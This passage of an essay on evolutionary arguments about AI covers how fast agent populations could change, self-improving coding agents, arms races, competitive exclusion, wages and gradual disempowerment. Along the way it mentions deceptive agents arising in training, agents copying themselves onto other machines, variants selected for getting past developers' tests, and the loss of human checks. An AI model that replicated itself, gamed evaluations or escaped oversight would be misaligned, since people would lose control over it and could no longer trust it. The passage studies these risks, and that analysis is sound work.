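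A deceptive model is therefore not evidence that evolution has occurred, and Boudry and Friederich are right to resist that inference. But if training already produces deceptive agents, deception doesn't have to evolve from scratch, as it did in Avida. Selection only has to spread it, which could happen much faster than blind mutation could produce it.

Training can also counteract selfish traits. Random errors in Tierra had no tendency to make programs more helpful, whereas Claude's rewriting seems to have nudged prompts towards careful work even when nothing rewarded it. Such a bias would act at every copying. It wasn't strong enough in the market that charged for tokens, where 25 rounds of selection reduced accuracy to 10%.

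## How fast AI populations could change, and how arms races build up

In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every token, selection made the population far less accurate within 25 rounds. Twenty-five human generations take about 600 years. The fourth premise, that AI populations change far faster than living ones, rests on this contrast, as does Steels's remark, in the release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that the potential speed of AI evolution is "deeply alarming".

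AI agents could evolve quickly because their generations can be short, people or AI systems can design variations instead of waiting for useful ones to arise by chance, and agents can adopt working parts from unrelated systems. Bacteria also have short generations and acquire genes from one another, which helps antibiotic resistance spread, but they can't design their variations.

### Short generations

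Take a variant that leaves 5% more copies than its rivals in every generation. The ratio of the variant to the rest of the population then grows by 5% each time:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_t$ is the variant's share after $t$ generations and $s$ is its advantage. To go from one in a million to half the population, the ratio of the variant to everything else has to grow about a millionfold. With a 5% advantage, that takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.05), or about 283 generations. This is about nine months if a generation lasts a day, and about 7,100 years if it lasts 25 years, as in humans. A larger advantage would shorten both times.

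| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | At one day each | At three months each | At 25 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,388 | 3.8 years | 347 years | 34,700 years |
| 5% | 283 | 9 months | 71 years | 7,100 years |
| 20% | 76 | 11 weeks | 19 years | 1,900 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20 days | 5 years | 500 years |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Claude Opus 4.5. At that pace, if every generation is a new release from a leading laboratory, a 5% advantage takes most of a human lifetime to matter.

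The variant's share of the population also grows slowly at first. With a 5% advantage, its numbers double about every 14 generations, and it needs 189 generations to reach 1% of the population but only 94 more to reach half. After 100 generations, a random sample of 1,000 agents would have a 12% chance of including even one copy. Many variants die out early, because a new variant may start as a single copy, which can disappear by chance. In a standard model where the number of copies varies at random, a single copy with a 5% advantage has about a 9% chance of founding a lasting line.

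The calculation leaves out the computing resources each generation needs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents rewrite their own code but left the model's weights unchanged, because training a large model takes so much computing power. Daily generations are realistic for scaffolds and perhaps for small adapters, but not for large models trained from scratch. Each variant also needs hardware to run on while it competes. If all the hardware is in use, a better agent can spread only as fast as older ones stop running.

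Copying alone doesn't supply variation. A million exact copies of one agent can do more work than a single copy, but they are all the same variant, so selection can't choose between them. A computer worm that only made exact copies of itself would be unchanged after a thousand generations.

Hendrycks's claim that generations matter more than years holds only if each generation faces its own round of selection. An agent's 5% advantage might depend on customers who review their contracts once a year. Copying that agent every day would not make the customers decide any sooner, so the 283 rounds would still take 283 years.

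Hendrycks also claims that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and "millions or billions" into a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every 2.5 seconds. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves to an easy target, which would allow 700,000 to 1.4 million generations in 80 years if the copying never stopped. At the 28 to 51 hours Anthropic estimated for Qwen3.5-9B on television boxes, there would be 14,000 to 25,000. The self-rewriting agents of Zhang and colleagues produced 80 new versions in about two weeks, working on two at a time, so no line of descent could be much more than 40 generations long. At that rate, there would be about 83,000 generations in 80 years.

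Hendrycks adds that modifications could come hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Most modifications, however, produce no lasting improvement. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs in which language models improved programs over 100 rounds of rewriting. The best program at the end was typically only four to six steps from the first one.

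A million generations in a lifetime is therefore at the limit of what anyone has demonstrated, and a billion is far beyond it. But Hendrycks doesn't need either number, because a few hundred generations are enough for a modest advantage to transform a population. If agents really did compete and were replaced daily, that would happen within a year.

### Variation by design

A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model can instead read the program, guess why it performs badly and propose a fix. It also starts with many human habits and solutions. *Instrumental succession* compares pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, with Lamarckian inheritance, because patterns that people use often become part of the model's structure.

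AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines this kind of variation with selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones. An evaluator, normally supplied by the user, then scores the new versions. This is a breeder scenario because the user decides what counts as success.

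The measured gains are useful but mostly small. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one heavily used piece of code in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, by up to 32.5%. Such work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. According to Google Cloud, a scheduling method that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has since used the system's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. These are a company's reports on its own product, but *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that uses a similar method, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

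Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Müller and colleagues warn of "self-accelerating feedback" from loops like this, and they say that anyone who guesses at the timescale should do so with restrained confidence. A 1% saving is too small to make the loop strong, because even if every round saved another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

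Zhang and colleagues tested a tighter loop, in which agents modify their own code. Their Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of coding agents described earlier, starts with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It favours parents that score well and have few offspring, and each parent reads its own test logs before adding a feature to its code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had better editing tools, for example, and made several attempts at a problem before choosing the best one.

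In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved offspring could not use their improvements to make better modifications. The agents got better in the early rounds and then nearly stopped improving. This is the best evidence here that designed variation can improve the process that produces it. Another run had no archive, so each version could build only on the latest one, and it also did worse than the full run. In the full run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through versions that scored below their parents. A system that kept only the current best would have discarded those versions.

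Some of the measured gain came from choosing agents by their scores on a small test. In a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. The loop did not change the underlying model, and people had fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring.

Other systems loosen these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent, which preceded the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure they use to make modifications. An improvement to that procedure could speed up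 every later change, so these systems are more relevant to self-accelerating evolution than a faster piece of Gemini code is.

But scores can rise even when programs change little. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard tuning method that tested 24 settings. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. About 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

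Faster search also finds weaknesses in a test faster, so scores can rise while the programs get worse at what the scores are meant to measure. On programming problems with a hidden final test, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system named OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden test, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

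The pace also depends on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the goals and constraints that would guide it to valid solutions. The computer could score a new program quickly, but only after somebody had worked out what to score. In an ecosystem scenario, an agent's survival would be the score, so nobody would have to do this work, which would remove both a cause of delay and human control.

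### Borrowed parts

The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to borrow code, adapters and merged models much as bacteria borrow resistance genes. They also compare this borrowing with cancer, which reuses growth programs already in the body's genome. Stuff explains that, under this proposal, a language model could predict what it needs to survive and replicate, and then find code that meets those needs.

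Borrowing parts from other lineages would save the time it takes to invent each one again. If two lineages each discover a useful change, either can copy the other's instead of having to discover both itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides evidence that parts can work in a new setting. Zhang and colleagues tested other models in the scaffold that had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks in this scaffold, compared with 19% in the original one. OpenAI's o3-mini improved much less, from 23% to 33%, so a part that greatly helps one model may help another less.

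Pelleriti and colleagues also measured a simple kind of borrowing, in which the language model makes a program use an outside library. The odds of improving the score were 3.6 times as high for these changes as for others. But only 104 of more than 10,000 recorded changes were of this kind, and people who rechecked the model-assigned labels often disagreed with them.

In all these cases, the agent borrows from a public stock that people built. Defenders can inspect and use that stock too, but they can't inspect what one private agent passes to another.

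### Arms races among living things

Adapting quickly may not make a population safer if its competitors are adapting too. In 1973, the American palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within many groups of fossil organisms, old lineages were about as likely to die out as young ones. If lineages got steadily better at surviving, the old ones should have been safer. Van Valen proposed that a species' enemies and competitors also evolve, so it has to keep adapting to avoid falling behind. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

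In "Arms Races Between and Within Species" (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that the two sides of an arms race often have unequal stakes. A rabbit that loses a race against a fox loses its life, but a fox that loses misses only a meal, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. Selection to resist an enemy is also weaker when that enemy is rare. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled their hosts, while many of the hosts descend from birds that never met a cuckoo.

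Both asymmetries apply to tests of AI agents. A variant that fails a developer's test may leave no copies, whereas a developer whose test misses one bad variant usually suffers a small loss, and most users never encounter that variant. Selection for getting past tests could therefore be stronger than the pressure on developers to improve them. Unlike rabbits and birds, however, a developer can foresee a failure and strengthen the test before it happens.

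The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij described a broader process in *Evolution and Escalation* (1987). Over hundreds of millions of years, sea snails and clams evolved thicker shells, narrower openings and deeper burrows, while crabs and other predators evolved stronger ways of breaking in. Drill holes and repaired cracks in fossil shells are evidence of these attacks. Vermeij did not think each predator evolved in step with its prey. A crab's claws may evolve mainly in response to larger predators and rival crabs, but they still harm the snails it eats. By the same reasoning, competition between AI agents could harm people even if no agent was adapting to them.

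Escalation has drawbacks that often stop it. The rough-skinned newt of western North America carries enough poison to kill most animals that eat it, but some garter snakes have evolved resistance. Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr. found that the more resistant snakes crawl more slowly, which presumably makes them easier to catch. In some places the snakes are now so resistant that local newts can't harm them, and the race there has effectively ended. Armour also takes food and energy to build, and Vermeij argued that major bouts of escalation depended on a growing supply of both.

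Dawkins and Krebs listed several possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may die out. One side may reach its best possible design and keep the other from reaching its own, or both may settle at a point where no small change helps either. The race may also cycle, with both sides returning to earlier designs.

A slow-breeding species can survive a fast-breeding one. Bacteria can reproduce many times in a day, yet humans survive them, partly because our immune cells also evolve rapidly. Cells that recognise an invader multiply, their antibody genes mutate, and the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply further, all within days. People facing quickly evolving AI agents would need something comparable, such as automated systems that generate attacks and test defences against them.

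### Rival programs in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) staged an arms race between programs written by a language model in Core War, a 1984 game. In the game, short programs called warriors share one computer memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Some scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an enemy before striking. The programs can run only on a simulated machine, so they can't harm real ones.

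The researchers first had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, write warriors without any evolution. On average, these warriors beat 1.7% of 294 human-written ones. The researchers then ran a separate search against each human warrior, in which the model repeatedly rewrote promising programs and the results of games determined which ones were kept. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human ones. The model's designs needed selection to become competitive, and selection against one fixed opponent produced warriors that were good mainly against that opponent.

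In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior that had to fight the champions of earlier rounds, then joined them as an opponent for the next. Over 96 such runs, this rivalry among AI programs made them steadily better at beating human-written warriors they had never faced. One of the AI warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones.

Warriors from separate runs with different starting points also grew more alike in which human opponents they beat and lost to, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The tendency was weak and showed up only across many runs.

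The arms race often went in circles when each new warrior had to beat only the previous champion. One warrior would beat a second, which beat a third, which beat the first. Making each new warrior face up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of these circles by 77%. Similarly, defenders that stop preparing for old attacks can become vulnerable to them again.

The race slowed as it went on, partly because of its design. As the list of opponents grew, each new champion changed the list less. On the curve that Kumar and colleagues fitted to the data, the warriors would need an exponential number of rounds to converge completely. The race was also not truly two-sided, because old champions did not adapt to new ones. The researchers suggest future experiments in which many agents adapt at once, which would resemble computer security more closely and could be less stable.

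### Escalation by small steps

Hendrycks describes how companies in an arms race could gradually hand control to AI agents without any dramatic decision. At first, people check an agent's work carefully. After months or years without correcting anything, they stop checking to save money. Once an agent has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed instructions, the company simply asks it for a new campaign. Later, the company may give the agent access to a bank account or the power to hire and fire.

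A clean record is weak evidence that the next step is safe. In a hypothetical example, a company loosens its supervision after every year without a serious failure, and each loosening doubles the monthly chance of one, which starts at 0.1%. After five clean years, the monthly chance is 3.2%, or 32 times as high. About 69% of companies that follow this rule would reach that point without a serious failure, and roughly a third of those would have one in the sixth year.

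Competition gives companies a reason to take such steps even if they know the risk. For example, two companies might have agents with equal autonomy. A company that gets one step ahead takes $10 million in business from its rival. The first step costs a company $1 million in expected accidents, the second costs $2 million, and so on.

| | Rival holds back | Rival takes the first step |
|---|---|---|
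| Company holds back | $0 | −$10 million |
| Company takes the first step | +$9 million | −$1 million |

The company is $9 million better off if it takes the step, whatever its rival does. So both take it, and each has spent $1 million without getting ahead. The same reasoning applies to each of the first nine steps, which cost each company $45 million in total. They stop there because the tenth step would cost as much as the lead is worth. Neither would have chosen this outcome at the beginning, but at every step, holding back alone would have cost more than going ahead.

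This race levels off because each step costs more than the last. If every step cost $1 million, the race would continue as long as there were steps to take. It would also go further if other people bore part of the damage. If they bore half, the companies would take 19 steps, and each company's agents would cause $190 million of damage instead of $45 million. The model assumes that companies look only one step ahead. Companies that expect to face each other for years might hold back, especially if they could agree to slow down. A developer may also decide that a step costs too much, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

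An outsider usually can't see these costs but may be able to see how strongly rivals react to each other. The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for arms races between countries on this basis, and a simple version works for companies. Let $x$ and $y$ be the hours that two companies allow their agents to work without a human check. Each would allow two hours if it had no rival, and adds a fraction $k$ of whatever its rival allowed last time:

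$$x_{t+1} = 2 + k\,y_t \qquad\qquad y_{t+1} = 2 + k\,x_t$$

If $k$ is 0.8, the limits rise from 2 hours to 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9, and level off at 10. If $k$ is 1.1, they rise from 2 hours to 4.2, 6.6 and 9.3, and pass 100 after 18 rounds. The first few figures look similar, and each increase might seem reasonable in both cases, but the increases shrink in the first race and grow in the second.

If the companies react differently, whether the race runs away depends on the product of their reactions. A company that adds 1.5 times its rival's limit will not start a runaway race if the rival adds only 0.6 times the first company's, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is less than 1. One cautious company can therefore keep the race from running away. But the race can still level off at a dangerous point. In this example, the first company's limit would settle at 50 hours and its rival's at 32, far above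 the two hours that each would have allowed by itself.

Real races also have limits that these equations leave out. Companies can run out of computing power and money, much as animals can run short of the food they need to grow armour. A runaway race in autonomy would also end once companies had no human checks left to remove, even if they all still had money to spend.

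## How competition could displace humans and other species

One population crowds out another only when both depend on the same scarce resource. Bacteria in hot springs evolve far faster than people do but hardly affect them, because the two depend on different resources. A population of AI agents could likewise evolve a thousand times faster than humans without displacing anyone. The fifth premise of the evolutionary argument therefore needs its own evidence, however fast AI changes.

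### Competitive exclusion

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in the same tubes on a fixed supply of bacteria. Each species did well alone, but when they were grown together, *P. aurelia* persisted and *P. caudatum* died out. When Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, both survived, because one fed mainly on bacteria in the liquid and the other on yeast at the bottom. Ecologists call the first result competitive exclusion. If two populations live on exactly the same limiting resource and one has even a slight advantage, the other eventually disappears.

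Gause was testing equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had worked out independently in the 1920s:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1+\alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right) \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2N_2\left(1-\frac{N_2+\alpha_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the two populations, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their maximum growth rates. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are their carrying capacities, the numbers the environment could support if the other population were absent. The two $\alpha$ terms measure how much the populations' resource needs overlap. If $\alpha_{12}$ is 0.8, each member of population 2 uses as much of the resources population 1 needs as 0.8 of a member of population 1 would.

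Suppose population 1 has a carrying capacity of 100 and population 2 has a carrying capacity of 200. Each member of population 2 takes up 0.8 of a place in population 1's capacity, and each member of population 1 takes up 0.5 of a place in population 2's. At its limit of 200, population 2 takes up the equivalent of 160 places, more than the 100 that population 1 has, so population 1 shrinks until it is extinct. Population 1 can't displace population 2, because even at its limit of 100 it takes up only 50 of population 2's 200 places.

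If the effect falls from 0.8 to 0.3, population 2 takes up at most 60 of the 100 places. Both populations then survive, with about 47 members in population 1 and 176 in population 2.

The growth rates don't affect the final numbers in either case, whether population 2 doubles every hour or every century. Evolution affects those numbers only by changing the other terms, for example by helping population 2 use resources it didn't use before or by raising its carrying capacity. The next table keeps population 2's effect on population 1 at 0.3 and increases population 2's carrying capacity.

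| Carrying capacity of population 2 | Final size of population 1 | Final size of population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47 | 176 |
| 250 | 29 | 235 |
| 300 | 12 | 294 |
| 334 or more | 0 | Its full carrying capacity |

A small overlap therefore protects population 1 only while population 2 stays small enough. With an effect of 0.01, population 1 would die out only if population 2's carrying capacity exceeded 10,000.

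The equations also imply that populations that breed slowly decline slowly. In the first example, population 1 eventually shrinks at 0.6 times its maximum growth rate. A population that can grow by at most 3% a year, roughly the human limit, would then halve about every 39 years. This slow decline is partly an artefact of using the same $r$ for growth and decline, whereas people who can't get food die within weeks.

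### What AI and living things both need

Computers need electricity, as do homes, hospitals and water pumps. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. Competition for electricity is small so far, though it is greater where data centres cluster.

Machines could come to compete with living things most directly for land, because plants and solar panels both need sunlight. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person. Solar panels covering that area, at an average of 10 watts per square metre, would supply 20 kilowatts, enough to run about 15 of the data-centre chips that Palisade used in its replication tests. Many data centres also evaporate fresh water for cooling, which matters in a dry region but hardly at all in a wet one.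 Houses and data centres both need copper for power lines, but computers don't need phosphorus in the quantities that crops do. Humans, unlike other species, also compete with AI for paid work.

Markets allocate most of these resources. The ecologist David Tilman proposed that when several species compete for one limiting resource, the species that can maintain its population on the lowest level of it wins. In a market, scarcity raises the price. One of those data-centre chips rents for $2.50 to $4 an hour and uses about 13 cents' worth of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the price of electricity rose tenfold, the owner would still earn more than a dollar an hour by leaving the chip on. A household that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day would see its bill rise from $1 a day to $10, and many households would have to cut back, even if the chip's owner had no hostility towards them.

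The agents running on the chip also do not have to be cleverer than people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple but manipulates the mammals it infects.

Some biologists expect little conflict between humans and machines containing AI. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, argues that the two do best in such different environments that they might separate, much as one species splits into two. He thinks harm to living things might be minimal if humans and AI both behave intelligently.

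Computers don't breathe or eat, and they run well in cold, dry places where few people want to live, so there is good reason to expect $\alpha_{12}$ to be below 1. But as the table shows, low overlap offers no protection if the AI population becomes large enough. Companies also put data centres near power lines, cables and water supplies that people built for themselves. An agent population that had filled the easy sites would have a reason to expand into deserts, the seabed or space, but it could do so without giving up the sites it already had.

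### Copies and wages

Since his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First," the economist Robin Hanson has studied how copyable minds would affect an economy. The workers he describes are software emulations of human brains, but most of his reasoning applies to any software that can do a person's job.

Suppose an agent does work that pays $20 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Its owner can earn another $18 an hour by running a second copy, and other owners can do the same. They keep adding copies until the extra labour pushes the wage down close to $2. A person who needs $5 an hour for food and rent can't live on that wage, even if nobody meant them any harm. Thomas Malthus described a similar process for human populations in 1798, but agents can be copied much faster than people can raise new workers.

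Hanson allows that humans could survive. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy that doubles in size about every month, in which ordinary people live comfortably as retired investors. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he argued that wages might rise before they fall. While machines can do only some of the work, they make the people who do the rest more productive. Wages fall later, as machines become cheap enough to do most jobs. Workers could therefore learn little about their future wages from an early rise. People with no savings would need help from the state or charity, and everyone else would need courts to keep protecting their property.

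One objection is that copying software doesn't build chips or power stations. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and in laboratory tests the agents copied themselves onto machines that people had already made. In the equations, hardware sets AI's carrying capacity, and making more copies of software doesn't raise it. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention and continually get better at it.

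AI could displace some people before it can build its own factories, even if it may need them to replace all of humanity. Wheat depends on people to grow it, yet it covers more than 200 million hectares, much of it former forest and grassland, because growing it is profitable. Investors will likewise build data centres and power stations for as long as agents earn more than they cost. Owners could fill all the existing hardware with copies in days, but after that the population could grow only as fast as construction allowed.

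Another reply to Hanson draws on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, because that country's time is better spent on what it does best. The economist Noah Smith applied this to AI in 2024. He argued that computing power is limited, so people will save it for the tasks where it is most valuable and pay humans to do the others.

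How well those humans live depends on why computing power is scarce. In a hypothetical example, a machine can process ten invoices an hour and a person can process two. If an hour of machine time could earn $100 elsewhere, using the machine costs $10 per invoice, so the person can charge almost that much and earn about $20 an hour. If more chips reduce the value of an hour of machine time to $2, the person earns about 40 cents an hour.

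Now suppose chips are plentiful and electricity is the scarce input, so that an hour of machine work is worth exactly the price of the kilowatt-hour it uses. The person earns a fifth of that per hour, enough to buy 0.2 kilowatt-hours whether electricity costs ten cents or $100 per kilowatt-hour. Eight hours' work buys 1.6 kilowatt-hours, but a daily diet of 2,500 kilocalories contains 2.9. Food would probably also cost more per unit of energy than electricity, because crops capture much less of the sun's energy than solar panels do. The person therefore can't afford enough to eat, despite having a comparative advantage, a job and a wage that may look generous in dollars.

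Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to sell, but not that the price will cover their living costs. In this example, people could live on their wages only if they did at least 36% as much work per hour as a machine that draws one kilowatt. They would do better in jobs where customers preferred a human, as they might in nursing, sport or the priesthood, because adding machines would not increase the supply of human workers.

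Machines displaced working horses in a similar way. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million by 1960. There must still have been jobs in which horses were at the smallest disadvantage to tractors, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people own property, vote, and can change the rules under which they compete.

### Gradual disempowerment

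In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question whether people would keep that power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what these people want. If AI can fill all these roles, the institutions can carry on without satisfying anyone, even if no agent seizes power or breaks a rule.

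Each loss also makes the others more likely. As AI does more of the work, more income goes to its owners, who can spend some of it on influencing laws. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to please them than to please voters who pay little tax. Agents that write much of the news and entertainment shape what people consider normal. Someone who objects to one of these changes might ordinarily turn to another institution for help, but the other institutions are changing in the same direction.

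Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes a hypothetical in which one nation-state takes over another and eventually decides to dispense with its own humans. It advises people to stay economically relevant. That advice is sound for humanity, but competition makes it hard for anyone to follow, because a company that keeps its human staff for the good of the species pays the whole cost and gets very little of the benefit.

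Countries that depend on oil revenue offer the closest existing evidence of what happens when a government has less economic need for its citizens. Many of them have rulers who can ignore their citizens, and political scientists have argued that this is because oil funds the government instead of taxes. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work but still have considerable political influence. Both cases suggest that people can keep established rights after they are no longer economically needed, at least for some decades.

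But pensioners have working relatives, and Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but nobody has been able to measure its strength, because no society has yet tried to keep its people in charge when none of its institutions needed them.

### Harm as a by-product

A population can also displace others by changing the environment they share, as cyanobacteria did by releasing oxygen.

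According to *Spectres of Clock Evolution*, cyanobacteria arose around 3 billion years ago, and atmospheric oxygen began to rise sharply between 2.4 and 2.05 billion years ago. Oxygen is toxic to organisms that can't neutralise its reactive by-products or retreat to places with less of it, so the rise probably caused a major extinction. Some organisms that couldn't tolerate oxygen survived, and their descendants still live in mud and in animals' guts, where there is hardly any. The rise also made later life possible, including ours, because oxygen allowed the ozone layer to form, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

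An AI economy's most predictable waste product is heat. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this is 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundredfold increase would bring it to about 4 watts per square metre, which is close to the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. Energy use would take more than 230 years to rise that much at 2% growth a year, but 33 years if an automated economy doubled it every five years.

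The calculation applies to nuclear power and fossil fuels. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so a solar-powered economy would produce much less extra heat but cover much more land. Unlike cyanobacteria, people can measure a rise in temperature and respond within decades, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would still have the power to act.

### Other species

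Other species are more exposed to displacement than humans are, though most writing on this subject treats them as an illustration of what might happen to humans. Wild animals can't invest in data centres, sue developers or vote for limits on land use, and any legal protection they have exists because some people want it.

Human history shows how one species can displace others without hostility. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with about 390 million for humans and 630 million for their livestock. Pet and stray dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. People killed some wild mammals for food or to protect their herds, but much of the decline came from turning forest and grassland into farms, which farmers did to grow crops and without meaning to kill what lived there.

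Invasive species seem to offer a closer parallel, because they too arrive suddenly and multiply. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) compares one human society replacing another to grey squirrels displacing red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom. Grey squirrels came from North America in the nineteenth century. They do better on acorns and carry a virus that rarely harms them but kills red squirrels. Red squirrels have held on best in conifer forests, where grey squirrels have less of an advantage. In a 2023 assessment, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%.

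Those figures are weak evidence about competition, however, because the worst invaders kill directly. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds by eating them. Where newcomers only compete, native species often become rarer without dying out. Dov Sax, Steven Gaines and James Brown reported in 2002 that about 2,000 foreign plant species had established themselves in New Zealand beside a similar number of native ones, and that only three native plants had gone extinct. Other native plants may be declining too slowly for the count to show it, but this record is still a reason to doubt that competition alone would quickly eliminate other species. Software doesn't eat other species or infect them with disease, so a better precedent is farmers displacing wildlife because they need the land.

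Farms may also be where AI agents first affect wildlife directly. *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change* describes a future farm where agents control weeding robots, watering, fertiliser and pesticides to meet a single overall goal. If that goal is yield, the agents would treat wildflowers at the edge of a field as weeds, and with good sensors they would miss fewer of them than a farmer would. The paper predicts full machine control only in places that people already manage closely, such as farms and plantations. It also notes that humans still design and employ the agents, so the effects can still be traced to human decisions.

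If AI displaced humans, it would not necessarily displace other species. After the Chernobyl accident emptied the surrounding land of people in 1986, wildlife did well there despite the radiation. Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues (2015) found as many elk, deer and boar as in uncontaminated nature reserves nearby, and about seven times as many wolves. If human numbers fell and AI had little use for farmland, many wild animals would benefit, while chickens and cattle would lose the people who breed them. If AI covered the same land with solar panels, both wild and farm animals would be worse off.

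### Whether dependence on people is a protection

AI's present dependence on humans might protect them. Butler supposed in his 1863 letter that machines would treat humans kindly for this reason. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models his idea mathematically and finds that dependence protects humans only under certain conditions.

In the model, each copy of an AI either spends all its resources on making more copies or uses a fraction $c$ of them to provide a service to humans. In each generation, with probability $p$, a shock such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown hits every copy in a lineage at once. Humans then restore some of the copies, and try to pick the helpful ones, with accuracy $s$.

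If humans pick at random, helpfulness never spreads. A helpful lineage may make humanity larger and better able to maintain computers, but its selfish rivals enjoy the same maintenance without paying for it. If humans pick well, helpfulness works like insurance, costing a lineage some growth in normal times and saving it after a shock. The share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is then:

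$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H}$$

Here $h_A$ is a lineage's ability to restore itself and $h_H$ is humans' ability to restore it. Where the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. The table uses a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%, as in one of Lo and Zhao's illustrations.

| Accuracy of human choices | Self-restoration as a share of human restoration | Helpful behaviour that selection favours |
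|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

With these values, the protection disappears once an AI lineage has about a fifth of the humans' ability to restore the lineage, even if it is not yet independent.

Humans can do much better by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, a reward worth an eighth of a copy's normal output makes up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection then favours copies that always help. Customers already do something like this when they pay for good work and refuse to pay for bad work.

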